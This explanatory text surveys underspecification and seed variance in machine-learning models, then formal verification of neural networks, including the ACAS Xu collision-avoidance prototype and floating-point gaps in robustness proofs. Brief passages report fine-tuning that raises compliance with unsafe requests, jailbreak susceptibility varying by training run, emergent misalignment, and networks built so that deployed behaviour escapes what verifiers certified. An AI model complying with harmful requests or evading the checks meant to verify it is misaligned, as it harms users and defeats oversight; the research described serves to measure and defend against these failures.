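The peak share infected is 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀, where R₀ is the reproduction number, and the share ever infected, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R₀z). If a government halves contacts, and so halves β, the epidemic stops growing in one case but only slows in the other. More early data would hardly help tell the two cases apart, because even when a tenth of the population is no longer susceptible, the growth rates are 0.17 and 0.16 per day, and ordinary reporting errors could hide that difference.

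A fitting program still has to return one pair of values for β and γ. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, the starting value chosen for the infectious period determined the forecast. Outside knowledge can identify the right pair. If doctors observe that patients stay infectious for ten days, γ must be 0.10, and the growth rate then fixes β at 0.30. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (2021) likewise finds that prior information on either rate makes the two much easier to separate, and that estimates from early data are sensitive to the share of cases that health services report.

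### The same pipeline with different seeds

Neural networks have millions of parameters or more, which leaves far more room for ties in test scores. D'Amour and colleagues mostly varied the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. The seed is chosen without regard to fairness or robustness, and in training it sets the initial values of the parameters, the order of the examples, or both.

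In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet's labelled photographs. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 24 times as large. On brightened versions, they averaged 60.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. A model's rank on one kind of corruption may also be a poor guide to its rank on another. Larger models first trained on 300 million images showed a similar pattern when only the random seed for their final training stage changed.

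The medical experiments used two research pipelines whose developers had validated them only on randomly held-out images. One detected eye disease caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina. The researchers retrained it with different seeds and tested the resulting models on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance on these images varied more with the seed than one would expect from the ordinary test. The other pipeline recognised skin conditions. Its overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but its accuracy within particular skin types was not. The evidence on skin types is somewhat weaker, because small groups of patients give noisier scores than a whole test set, and trained laypeople had estimated the skin types from photographs.

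To study language models, D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, which Google released in 2018. They pretrained it on general text five times, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task, which gave 100 models for each task. One task was to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Models trained with different seeds varied in how much they relied on the association between gender and occupation, for example by linking "she" more readily to a nurse than to a surgeon.

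The hospital experiment used models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from electronic health records. These records contain signs of the patient's condition, such as blood values, and of how the ward operates, such as the time of day and the choice of laboratory tests. Both kinds of signs help prediction in the hospitals that supplied the data, but ward routines differ elsewhere. The researchers trained models with different seeds and types of recurrent unit, a building block for processing sequences. When they altered the times and laboratory orders in test records, the predictions of models with similar scores on the original records changed by different amounts. The specification covered predictive accuracy but not which signals a model may use.

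### Requirements as stress tests

As a first step, D'Amour and Heller want developers to write the requirements they have in mind as stress tests. For the retinal model, a requirement might be that accuracy falls by no more than one point on a new camera. The developers then keep only the members of F* that also pass this test. Some stress tests score groups, such as skin types, separately. Others change the source or appearance of the data, for example by using a different camera or pixelating the images. A third kind alters one detail of an input, such as a pronoun, and compares the model's outputs before and after the change.

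Once developers can measure a requirement, they can train the model to meet it, for instance by adding altered examples to the training data. They can also build the requirement into the model. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) does this for a model of prostate cancer risk, using what clinicians expect from experience. It draws on shape constraints, which can require, for example, that predicted risk never fall as a certain measurement rises.

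Each stress test is only a partial specification. A developer who doesn't anticipate a new camera won't test for one, and a model's success on pixelated images gives little assurance that it will handle low-contrast ones. The tests also rest on assumptions, such as that blurring a photograph with software reproduces the blur of a moving lens, which it may not. D'Amour and Heller expect developers to repeat the process, because the requirements and the world change.

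Retraining with new seeds can point to unstated requirements, since wide disagreement between the resulting models shows that something is undetermined. Agreement is weaker evidence that the requirements are complete. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) deliberately searches for strong models that rely on different inputs. On METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, it found three whose lists of important genes shared no genes with those from ten ordinary training runs, so the ten runs had covered only part of F*.

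### Measurements in newer models

Later work finds the effect in speech and language models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser built on a language model of about two billion parameters. They trained it on 460 hours of read English, once with each of six random seeds. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the six runs' word error rates, roughly the percentage of words the system gets wrong, differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a set of volunteer recordings not used in training, they differed by 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest.

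The seed also changed how much error rates differed between groups. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, error rates varied by 4.68 points across seeds, while the usual 95 per cent interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. That interval accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for variation between training runs. To compare the seed with a design choice, Ginjala and colleagues trained nine models, combining three seeds with three levels of audio compression. They divided the gap in error rate between the best- and worst-served ethnic groups by the overall error rate. The seed accounted for 85.3 per cent of the variation in this normalised gap and compression for 8.3 per cent. Compression accounted for most of the variation in the gaps for gender (87.5 per cent) and age (90.8 per cent).

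This spread gives a rule for comparing two systems that have each been trained once. If retraining gives a standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent runs has standard deviation √2σ, and 95 per cent of such differences lie within 1.96 × √2σ, or about 2.77σ. With σ = 0.108 for the ethnicity gap, two systems must differ by more than 0.30 for the seed to be an unlikely explanation. This threshold is rough because the estimate of σ comes from only six runs.

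*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a similar correction for medical imaging. An earlier analysis estimated that in 86 per cent of classification papers, the claim to outperform rivals had a more than 5 per cent chance of being false, but it did not count variation between random seeds. When that variation is included, a paper needs stronger evidence to support such a claim.

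Safety scores can also vary with the random seed used in fine-tuning. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small language models on harmless question-and-answer data, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each resulting model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, one version of Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73 per cent and another 82 per cent. Part of that difference comes from randomness in generating the answers, which is a setting of the test software. Fine-tuning increased harmfulness in every combination they tried, so the seed affected only the size of the increase. In a larger experiment on 150 safety-trained models, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that which harmful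 requests a model refuses depends more on its particular pretraining run than on its pretraining data.

### Why equal scores can hide different models

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, looked inside the models for a cause. They built an artificial world of 5,175 cities and pretrained 278 small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, on statements about distances and other geometric relations. They never gave the models the cities' coordinates. Only the seed differed between runs, and the final training losses were within 5 per cent of one another.

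They then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On new examples of the same kind, the median model got 89 per cent right. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of accuracy on the mixed examples. Only 15 models scored 30 per cent or more on them, and just two of those 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest loss, about as many as a random draw would give.

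Yang and Park attribute the difference to each model's internal map of the cities. When they supplied the true coordinates inside a model, average accuracy on mixed examples rose from 17 to 90 per cent. Scrambled coordinates did not improve accuracy. Training the internal activations of two poor models to resemble those of a good one raised their accuracy to 28 and 27 per cent. Training a poor model to imitate the good model's outputs made the two agree more often but left accuracy on mixed examples at about 7 per cent. This is strong evidence about cause in the artificial world, because the researchers changed the map and observed the result. They have no measure that reliably identifies a good map in advance, so a developer would have to fine-tune the model and test it.

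Researchers fine-tuned ten public language models with 160 million parameters and ten with 410 million to combine separately learned facts about invented people. At the larger size, accuracy ranged from 30 to 54 per cent depending on the pretraining seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) had earlier compared 50 pretraining runs from the same collection, with between 14 million and 410 million parameters, and found highly consistent training dynamics apart from a few outliers. The two results are compatible because runs can develop similarly on standard measures and still differ on a task those measures don't include.

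### How large the problem is

Some of the variation between seeds has little practical importance. A 2023 study by Jordan found that image classifiers that scored higher on one test set scored no higher on average on another, with a correlation of only 3.1 per cent. When the test data is similar to the training data, one seed may score higher than another only because it happens to fit those particular test examples.

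Average scores that vary little between random seeds can also support conclusions that hold across seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results for a three-billion-parameter model trained with three seeds, with and without a preliminary stage on artificial symbol strings. Without that stage, average scores across tasks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The stage added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so one seed would have been enough to show the benefit. On a grammar test, however, its effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a researcher using one seed could have reported either.

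Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule in one such case and found no strong runs with better alignment at similar or lower loss. This counts against the idea that any desired behaviour is available somewhere in F*, although the paper tested changes of schedule, not a large set of seeds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) separates eight kinds of bad behaviour and shows that models with different kinds of fine-tuning can have the same overall misalignment rate but different mixes of these behaviours.

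Sometimes the test score itself also varies between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model with everything fixed except the seed. Its 1,000-item benchmark implied a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and variation between runs was roughly twice as large. This variation makes training methods harder to compare, but it is easier to notice than underspecification because it shows up in ordinary test scores. Few developers look for either problem. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across seeds are rare for large models because fine-tuning them is expensive.

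For people subject to a model's decisions, the individual answers matter more than the average. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) draws on a result that two independently trained models disagree about as often as each of them errs. Suppose two models each give a wrong yes-or-no diagnosis to 50 patients in 1,000. They then disagree on about 50 patients. Exactly one model is wrong in each disagreement, so the two share about 25 errors. Roughly half of the patients each model misdiagnoses would have been diagnosed correctly under the other training seed. Better accuracy reduces the number of disputed cases, and a hospital could refer those cases to a doctor, but the shared errors would go unnoticed.

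### Proofs about one trained network

Mathematically verified robustness also depends on the random seed used in training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. For each of 100 images, they used a verifier to try to prove that changing any or all of the pixels by up to a fixed amount would not alter the network's answer. The networks' accuracy averaged 99.47 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For one of the amounts tested, the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points.

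The study's design partly explains the contrast. Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached 99.4 per cent accuracy, which kept the accuracies close. The largest spread occurred at the size of change where about half the proofs succeeded. The verifier was also limited to five minutes per image, so a missing proof does not always mean the network is fragile. Even so, the spread stayed above 20 points at the two neighbouring sizes they tested. For networks that detect frost in images of Mars, it was at most 11.8 points.

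A developer could train ten networks and keep the one with the most proofs. Those proofs would be valid even if the network did well only because of its random seed, since each proof applies to that particular network. But the network may not keep its advantage on other images. Le and Cao split their 100 images in half and compared the networks' results on the two halves. The correlation was at least 96.6 per cent for digits but fell as low as 31.1 per cent for the Mars images, where a good result on one half was therefore much weaker evidence of a good result on the other. If the developer later retrains the chosen network, even on the same data, the old proofs no longer apply to it.

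## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: proved properties and unsafe encounters

Each of Le and Cao's proofs concerns one answer about one image. But a network that steers an aircraft gives a new answer every second, and each answer changes the situation the next one responds to. Researchers have studied this problem most closely on an early version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved that its networks have several sensible properties, but later found encounters in which the same networks steer an aircraft into a near collision.

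### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS X is a family of systems meant to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on today's large commercial aircraft. The Xu version watches for another aircraft (the intruder) and gives its own aircraft (the ownship) one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn by 3.

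The designers calculated a score in advance for every advisory in every situation and stored the scores in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) lists the seven variables that define a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the ownship, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (τ) and the previous advisory. The table covers 120 million combinations of these, with five scores for each. Even after the designers thinned it by a factor of 180, it takes up more than 2 GB, and existing aircraft computers would need a table under about 120 MB. Newer hardware could hold the table, but certifying that hardware is slow and expensive.

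A single neural network trained to reproduce the scores needed only 2.4 MB, but it took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues therefore split the table by nine values of τ and five previous advisories, and trained a small network for each of the 45 combinations. Only one network has to run in a given situation, so the system was slightly faster than the table. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs and returns five scores, one per advisory.

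The final networks did about as well as the table in 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. A near mid-air collision occurred in 1.45 of every 10,000 encounters with the networks and 1.47 with the table. Julian and colleagues warned that simulation could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and suggested mathematical proof as a way to gain stronger assurance.

### Proofs about single decisions

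Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, supplied such proofs. Their properties have a form that is still standard, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, explain. A precondition P limits the inputs, usually to a box, and a postcondition Q limits the outputs. For a network N, the claim is

for every input x: P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x))

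Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. With distance ρ in feet, direction θ and relative heading ψ in radians, and speeds in feet per second, it reads:

If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

In these networks the lowest score marks the best advisory, so the property means that the network will always advise a turn.

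Testing cannot establish this, because the box contains infinitely many inputs. Each network has 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we know which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to linear equations that a standard algorithm, the simplex method, can solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns. Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, searches for an input in the box that breaks the property. It allows some units to hold inconsistent values for a while and repairs them one by one. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same unit several times. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds, though rounding errors in the solver's arithmetic leave a small doubt.

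Six of the ten properties held on every network they applied to. Checking property 3 on 42 networks took almost eight hours. Property 1 limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and slow. Checking it took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on four more. Solvers are much faster now. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports three tools that can bound a network's outputs over all of property 1's input box in 0.16 to 5.9 seconds on average, and it verifies properties 1, 3 and 4 on all the networks they cover.

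Two of the properties failed. Property 8 failed because a network disagreed with the original table, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain that network. Property 2 required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst choice when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which the solver gave an answer, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so the fault was in the property as written.

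Even a true property may guarantee little. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 feet sideways in that time, and a near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision will happen whatever the network advises. The property also allows a turn in either direction. It rules out the obvious fault of reporting no conflict just before a collision, but it cannot show that the system prevents collisions, a question Katz and colleagues left to later work.

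### Following the whole encounter

Properties like these are called open-loop because they concern the network alone. A closed-loop property also covers what happens when the aircraft acts on the advice. A network takes the situation as input and gives an advisory, the aircraft turns for a second, and the new situation goes to a network chosen partly based on the last advisory. The closed-loop requirement for ACAS Xu is that no such sequence should end in a near mid-air collision.

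Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove this for the full range of speeds and angles used in training. Their assumptions make the system's task easier than it would be in practice. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the ownship also keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and the sensors are perfect. They check for collisions only once a second, so a brief close pass between checks does not count. With no sensor noise or pilot delay, any collision that remains results from the advice.

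Their method depends on state quantization, which means rounding the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before the network reads them. All situations in one grid cell then produce the same advisory, so running the network once settles the whole cell. Bak and Tran work backwards from collisions, because most ordinary encounters never come near one:

1. They divide all the collision states into small sets. With cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 4 sets of positions, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion, which makes 1,267,200 combinations.
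2. For each combination, they run the equations of motion backwards for one second to find every state that could have led there under the assumed advisory.
3. They run the networks on the grid cells that cover those earlier states, and keep only the cells where a network really would have given that advisory.
4. They repeat the second and third steps from the cells that remain. If none remain, the system cannot reach that collision. If the search gets back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path from a valid start to a collision.
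5. They replay the start of that path with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the original system is unsafe. Otherwise they make the grid finer and try again.

Bak and Tran prove that this refinement eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original system. A safety proof for the rounded system would not apply to the original, but a collision replayed in the original shows that it is unsafe.

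### Near collisions in the original system

The attempted proof failed within a minute. Bak and Tran publish detailed traces of four near mid-air collisions in the original, unrounded system.

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Duration | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 58 s | The system advises a right turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft still come within 310 feet |
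| 114 | 1,100 | 61 s | The ownship turns back into the path of an intruder behind it |
| 964 | 1,198 | 75 s | The system keeps advising right turns while the aircraft also lose vertical separation |
| 111 | 390 | 159 s | The advice changes from weak left to strong right when the measured angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees |

In the second encounter, the aircraft start 61,462 feet apart at the same altitude, with the intruder behind the ownship and flying almost ten times as fast. The ownship is already moving clear of the intruder's path. If both flew straight, they would pass about 4,250 feet apart, as calculated from the published starting positions and speeds. For seven seconds the system reports no conflict. It then advises a weak right turn for 47 seconds, followed by a mixture of strong and weak right turns. At the end the aircraft are 253.5 feet apart. None of the ten properties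 that Katz and colleagues checked covers any moment of this encounter, so a network could satisfy all ten and still behave this way.

For the first encounter, Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help by letting the ownship turn earlier. It might, but the direction of the turn also matters. The right turn gradually brings the ownship onto nearly the same course as the intruder, which then overtakes it. By the same kind of calculation, a steady weak left turn starting at the same moment would have kept the aircraft about 2,700 feet apart.

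These failures are compatible with the good results in simulation. Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under their own ideal conditions. Each batch averaged about 17 collisions, or one in 88,000 encounters, when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when they started at different altitudes. Almost all these collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. In the 150 million encounters at different altitudes, no collision occurred with the ownship flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. The usual measure of risk compares the number of collisions with and without the system, so a system can score well if it prevents many collisions but causes a few new ones.

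All of this concerns an early research prototype, not the system that airlines or drone operators might use under the published ACAS Xu standards. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) still treat using neural networks to compress the table as a research proposal. They estimate that a table for the full standard would have about 1.2 billion states in each of its parts, compared with 53,792 in the simplified open-source version they study.

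### What the single-decision properties assumed

In Jackson and Zave's terms, the ten properties are a specification S, and the requirement R is that the aircraft stay apart. The proofs establish that the networks satisfy parts of S. Proving R would also require showing that a series of acceptable decisions produces a safe encounter, and nobody had shown this. The tail chase suggests why such a series may be unsafe. Each weak turn is a mild instruction, but 47 in a row turned the ownship through about 70 degrees.

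A fuller specification therefore has to state what counts as a collision, how the aircraft move, how often the system makes a decision, where encounters may begin, what the intruder may do and how long the guarantee lasts. For actual use, it would also need limits on sensor error and on the delay before the aircraft responds. Bak and Tran set both the error and the delay to zero. Each addition makes the claim more useful and usually increases the number of cases to check.

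Narrowing the claim can make a proof possible. When Bak and Tran limited the ownship to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe under their ideal conditions. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. This speed range is an envelope in the sense used earlier, but not a very practical one, since 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than most unmanned aircraft fly. The proof also applies only if the aircraft uses the rounded inputs in flight. The proof failed again at 950 to 1,000 feet per second.

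### Single decisions that do add up

Checking single decisions can guarantee safety for an unlimited time if the property checked is the right one, as Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) show in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They start from a control envelope, which defines the actions allowed in each state, and an invariant, a condition that stays true as long as the controller stays within the envelope. In their example of one car following another, full braking is always allowed, and other accelerations are allowed only under certain conditions on distance and speed.

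Write I(x) for the invariant and C(x, u) for the rule that action u is allowed in state x. The proof about the physical system establishes that every permitted start satisfies I, that no state satisfying I is a collision, and that any allowed action keeps I true until the next decision. The network then has to satisfy only

for every state x: I(x) ⇒ C(x, N(x))

This has the same form as property 3. If it holds, the first decision keeps the invariant true, so the second decision also starts from a safe state, and so does every later one. Unlike with the earlier properties, someone has proved in advance that a sequence of such decisions stays safe.

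Teuber and colleagues applied the method to a related set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. For intruders in level flight, they analysed eight networks, one for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict". The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed, and listing all their unsafe regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network. In one failure, the advice to the ownship changed from climb to descend, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The two successful proofs do not cover "clear of conflict" advice, and a less complete search with climbing or descending intruders found failures in those two networks too.

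The method starts from a proven rule and an invariant. For collision avoidance, Teuber and colleagues could take both from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues. For a new kind of vehicle, somebody has to find them, which may be harder than checking the network.

### What newer tools can prove

Recent work has made the checking step faster and more general. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to use one leading verifier on the network and the equations of motion together. If f gives the next state and π is the learned controller, then the combined system moves from x to g(x) = f(x, π(x)). To prove that it settles at a target state x*, one looks for a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of remaining energy. V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step:

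V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than x*

The verifier calculates guaranteed bounds on V(g(x)) − V(x) over a box of states. Where the bounds are too loose to decide, it cuts the box into smaller pieces and tries again, handling tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. Barrier functions, which show that a system stays out of unsafe states, require similar checks. Developers can train V alongside the controller, so they don't always have to find it by hand. The result holds only for the stated box and equations of motion.

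Other tools work forwards, computing the set of all states the system could be in after one step, two steps and so on. They need no V or invariant, but they approximate at each step. *Vancomycert* (2026) points out that the errors build up until the set is too large to be informative, so the guarantees cover only a limited time. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) reports that the standard test problems for these tools use small networks and fairly simple equations, and that no tool had yet managed one of them, the docking of a spacecraft. Timing is another assumption. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) replaces a controller that acts once a second with one that acts continuously, in a study of an aircraft taxiing on the ground.

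Christensen and colleagues instead use the original table as the specification. They compare each network with the table at every grid point and store the table's advisory wherever the two differ. In flight, the system checks these corrections first and uses the network only if it finds none. For the simplified horizontal system, the networks alone matched the table at 99.65 per cent of points, and the networks and corrections together take up less than 5 MiB. For the vertical system, they take up 223 MiB, most of it corrections.

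The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, and it rounds any situation between points to the nearest one. Christensen and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of completely correct outputs, where "correct" means identical to the table. The system will therefore reproduce any bad advisory in the table. Jeannin and colleagues had already found the original proposal for ACAS X to be unsafe in some cases.

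## Robustness proofs and the arithmetic of the deployed network

Engineers could write the properties for ACAS Xu in terms of distances, angles and speeds. An image classifier receives only pixel values, so engineers have no comparable quantities to use. Researchers usually prove local robustness instead, which means that every input within a distance ε of a reference input must get the same label, as in Le and Cao's proofs about handwritten digits.

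### What local robustness covers

Write F(x)[j] for the score that a network gives label j on input x, and suppose that label i has the highest score. The network is robust at x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and every label j ≠ i: F(x′)[i] − F(x′)[j] > 0

Most work measures the distance ‖x′ − x‖ by the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, ε = 0.05 lets every pixel change at once by up to 5 per cent of that range. A robustness proof holds for every input in its region, unlike a statistical certificate, which has a small stated chance of error.

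Interest in robustness grew after Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to see could alter the answers of very accurate networks. As Cordeiro and colleagues explain, robustness also gave researchers a formal specification. It needs only a labelled photograph and a value for ε, so researchers don't have to define the pictured object formally. Ideally, a specification would cover all the inputs the network will receive in use, but for most tasks that set has no precise mathematical definition, so researchers approximate it with small regions around the examples in a dataset.

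Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call this practice "data as specification" and object that the regions are too small to be of much use. They measured the distance between every two images of the same digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For every digit, even the closest two images were much farther apart than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. Proofs around all the training images would therefore cover none of the test images.

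Larger regions would not solve this. Geng and colleagues show a training image of a 1 that the network misreads as an 8 after a change of only 0.2. At ε = 0.5, no network could be robust for two different digits, because the regions around all images would include the same uniformly grey picture. The distance measure is part of the problem. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel hardly alters its appearance, but it can turn pixels at the edge of a stroke from black to white, which counts as a distance of nearly 1.

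Geng and colleagues propose specifying a digit by the network's internal activity instead. The specification is the pattern of units that are on, or off, for at least 99 per cent of the digit's training images. For the digit 1, they proved that the network labels every possible input with this pattern as a 1, and 84 per cent of the test images of a 1 have it. This is a large gain in coverage, but the pattern comes from the network under test, so if the network responds to the wrong features, the specification will contain the same mistake.

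### Rounded numbers and the order of addition

Even a proof about a small region may not apply to the program that people run. Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of each operation.

In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, a number has 53 significant binary digits. The format can hold every whole number up to 2⁵³, which is about nine quadrillion, but just above that it can hold only the even ones. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to show that the order of addition matters. Suppose the computer rounds towards minus infinity:

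(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

The exact answer is 1 in both cases. When the computer adds the 1 to 2⁵³, it cannot store the exact result, so it rounds down to 2⁵³, losing the 1. The number format also matters, because 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision (32 bits) and 1 in double precision.

A neuron may add thousands of products, in an order the network's designer rarely chooses. Parallel processors split a sum in different ways, software libraries switch between algorithms for the same layer, and some systems merge neighbouring layers to save time. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the network a verifier analyses and the one people deploy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition still used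 ONNX, an exchange format for networks. An ONNX file does not fix the order of operations.

This gap has invalidated proofs about ordinary networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, dimmed images until a verifier could only just prove robustness around them. They then searched the supposedly safe regions for images that the running network misclassified. Using 64 starting images and five standard ways of computing the network, they found misclassified images in 82 of 320 cases. On small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, they found them for 6 of 32 starting images with one method of computing on a graphics processor and for 25 with another.

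### Two verification problems

Szász and colleagues distinguish the problem verifiers solve from the one users care about. They write f for the network in real arithmetic and r for the same network in a deployment environment E, which includes the number format, hardware, software and order of operations. Each output is the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival, so the rival does not win if the output is zero or more.

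| | Theoretical problem | Deployed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every real-valued x within ε of the reference | Every x within ε that E can represent |
| Outputs | The single exact output f(x) | Every output z that E can produce for x |
| Claim to prove | f(x) ≥ 0 | z ≥ 0 for every such z |

If the order of operations varies between runs, the same input can produce different outputs. A verifier is theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of f, the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if everything it proves is true of r, the deployed network with rounding. Neither implies the other, since rounding can move an output across zero in either direction.

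Szász and colleagues prove their main results for the sum of a list of constants. Every network contains sums, so the same difficulty arises in networks. Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. The final range contains the exact sum whatever order the verifier adds in, so the method is theoretically sound. If the deployment environment always adds in one known order, the verifier can use that order, and its range will also contain the sum computed in deployment.

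When the environment may add in any order, this guarantee no longer holds, because for some sums the verifier's range misses a result that the environment can produce. In the example above, a verifier that subtracts 2⁵³ first gets a range containing only 1, which leaves out the possible answer 0. If it adds the 1 first, it gets a range from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2. Subtracting 2⁵³ then gives a range from 0 to 2, which includes both answers.

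A verifier could account for every order of addition by finding the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Szász and colleagues prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find the smallest result. They suspect that the general problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient general method for any NP-hard problem. More refined verifiers enclose a layer's possible values in shapes called polyhedra or zonotopes, but for a sum of constants these methods reduce to forms of interval arithmetic and have the same weakness.

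### What the verifiers missed

An adversary can exploit differences in arithmetic to build a network whose deployed behaviour departs from what a verifier proved. Szász and colleagues built five such networks from an MNIST classifier. Each labelled 98.11 per cent of test images correctly under normal conditions, but four fell to 0.11 per cent in at least one environment that the researchers tried. One network, running on a graphics processor, scored 98.11 per cent when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11 per cent when it processed them one at a time.

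The researchers then ran eight verifiers on 100 test images. In the table, "caught" means that the verifier certified none of the images for that network. Some order-sensitive networks are easy for a verifier to catch, and others are hard.

| Verifier | Method | Sensitive to precision | Sensitive to order: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | Intervals | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
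| MN-BaB | Polyhedra | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| β-CROWN (three set-ups) | Polyhedra | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| GCP-CROWN | Polyhedra | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| DeepPoly | Polyhedra | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| RefinePoly | Polyhedra | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| DeepZ | Zonotopes | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| RefineZono | Zonotopes | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |

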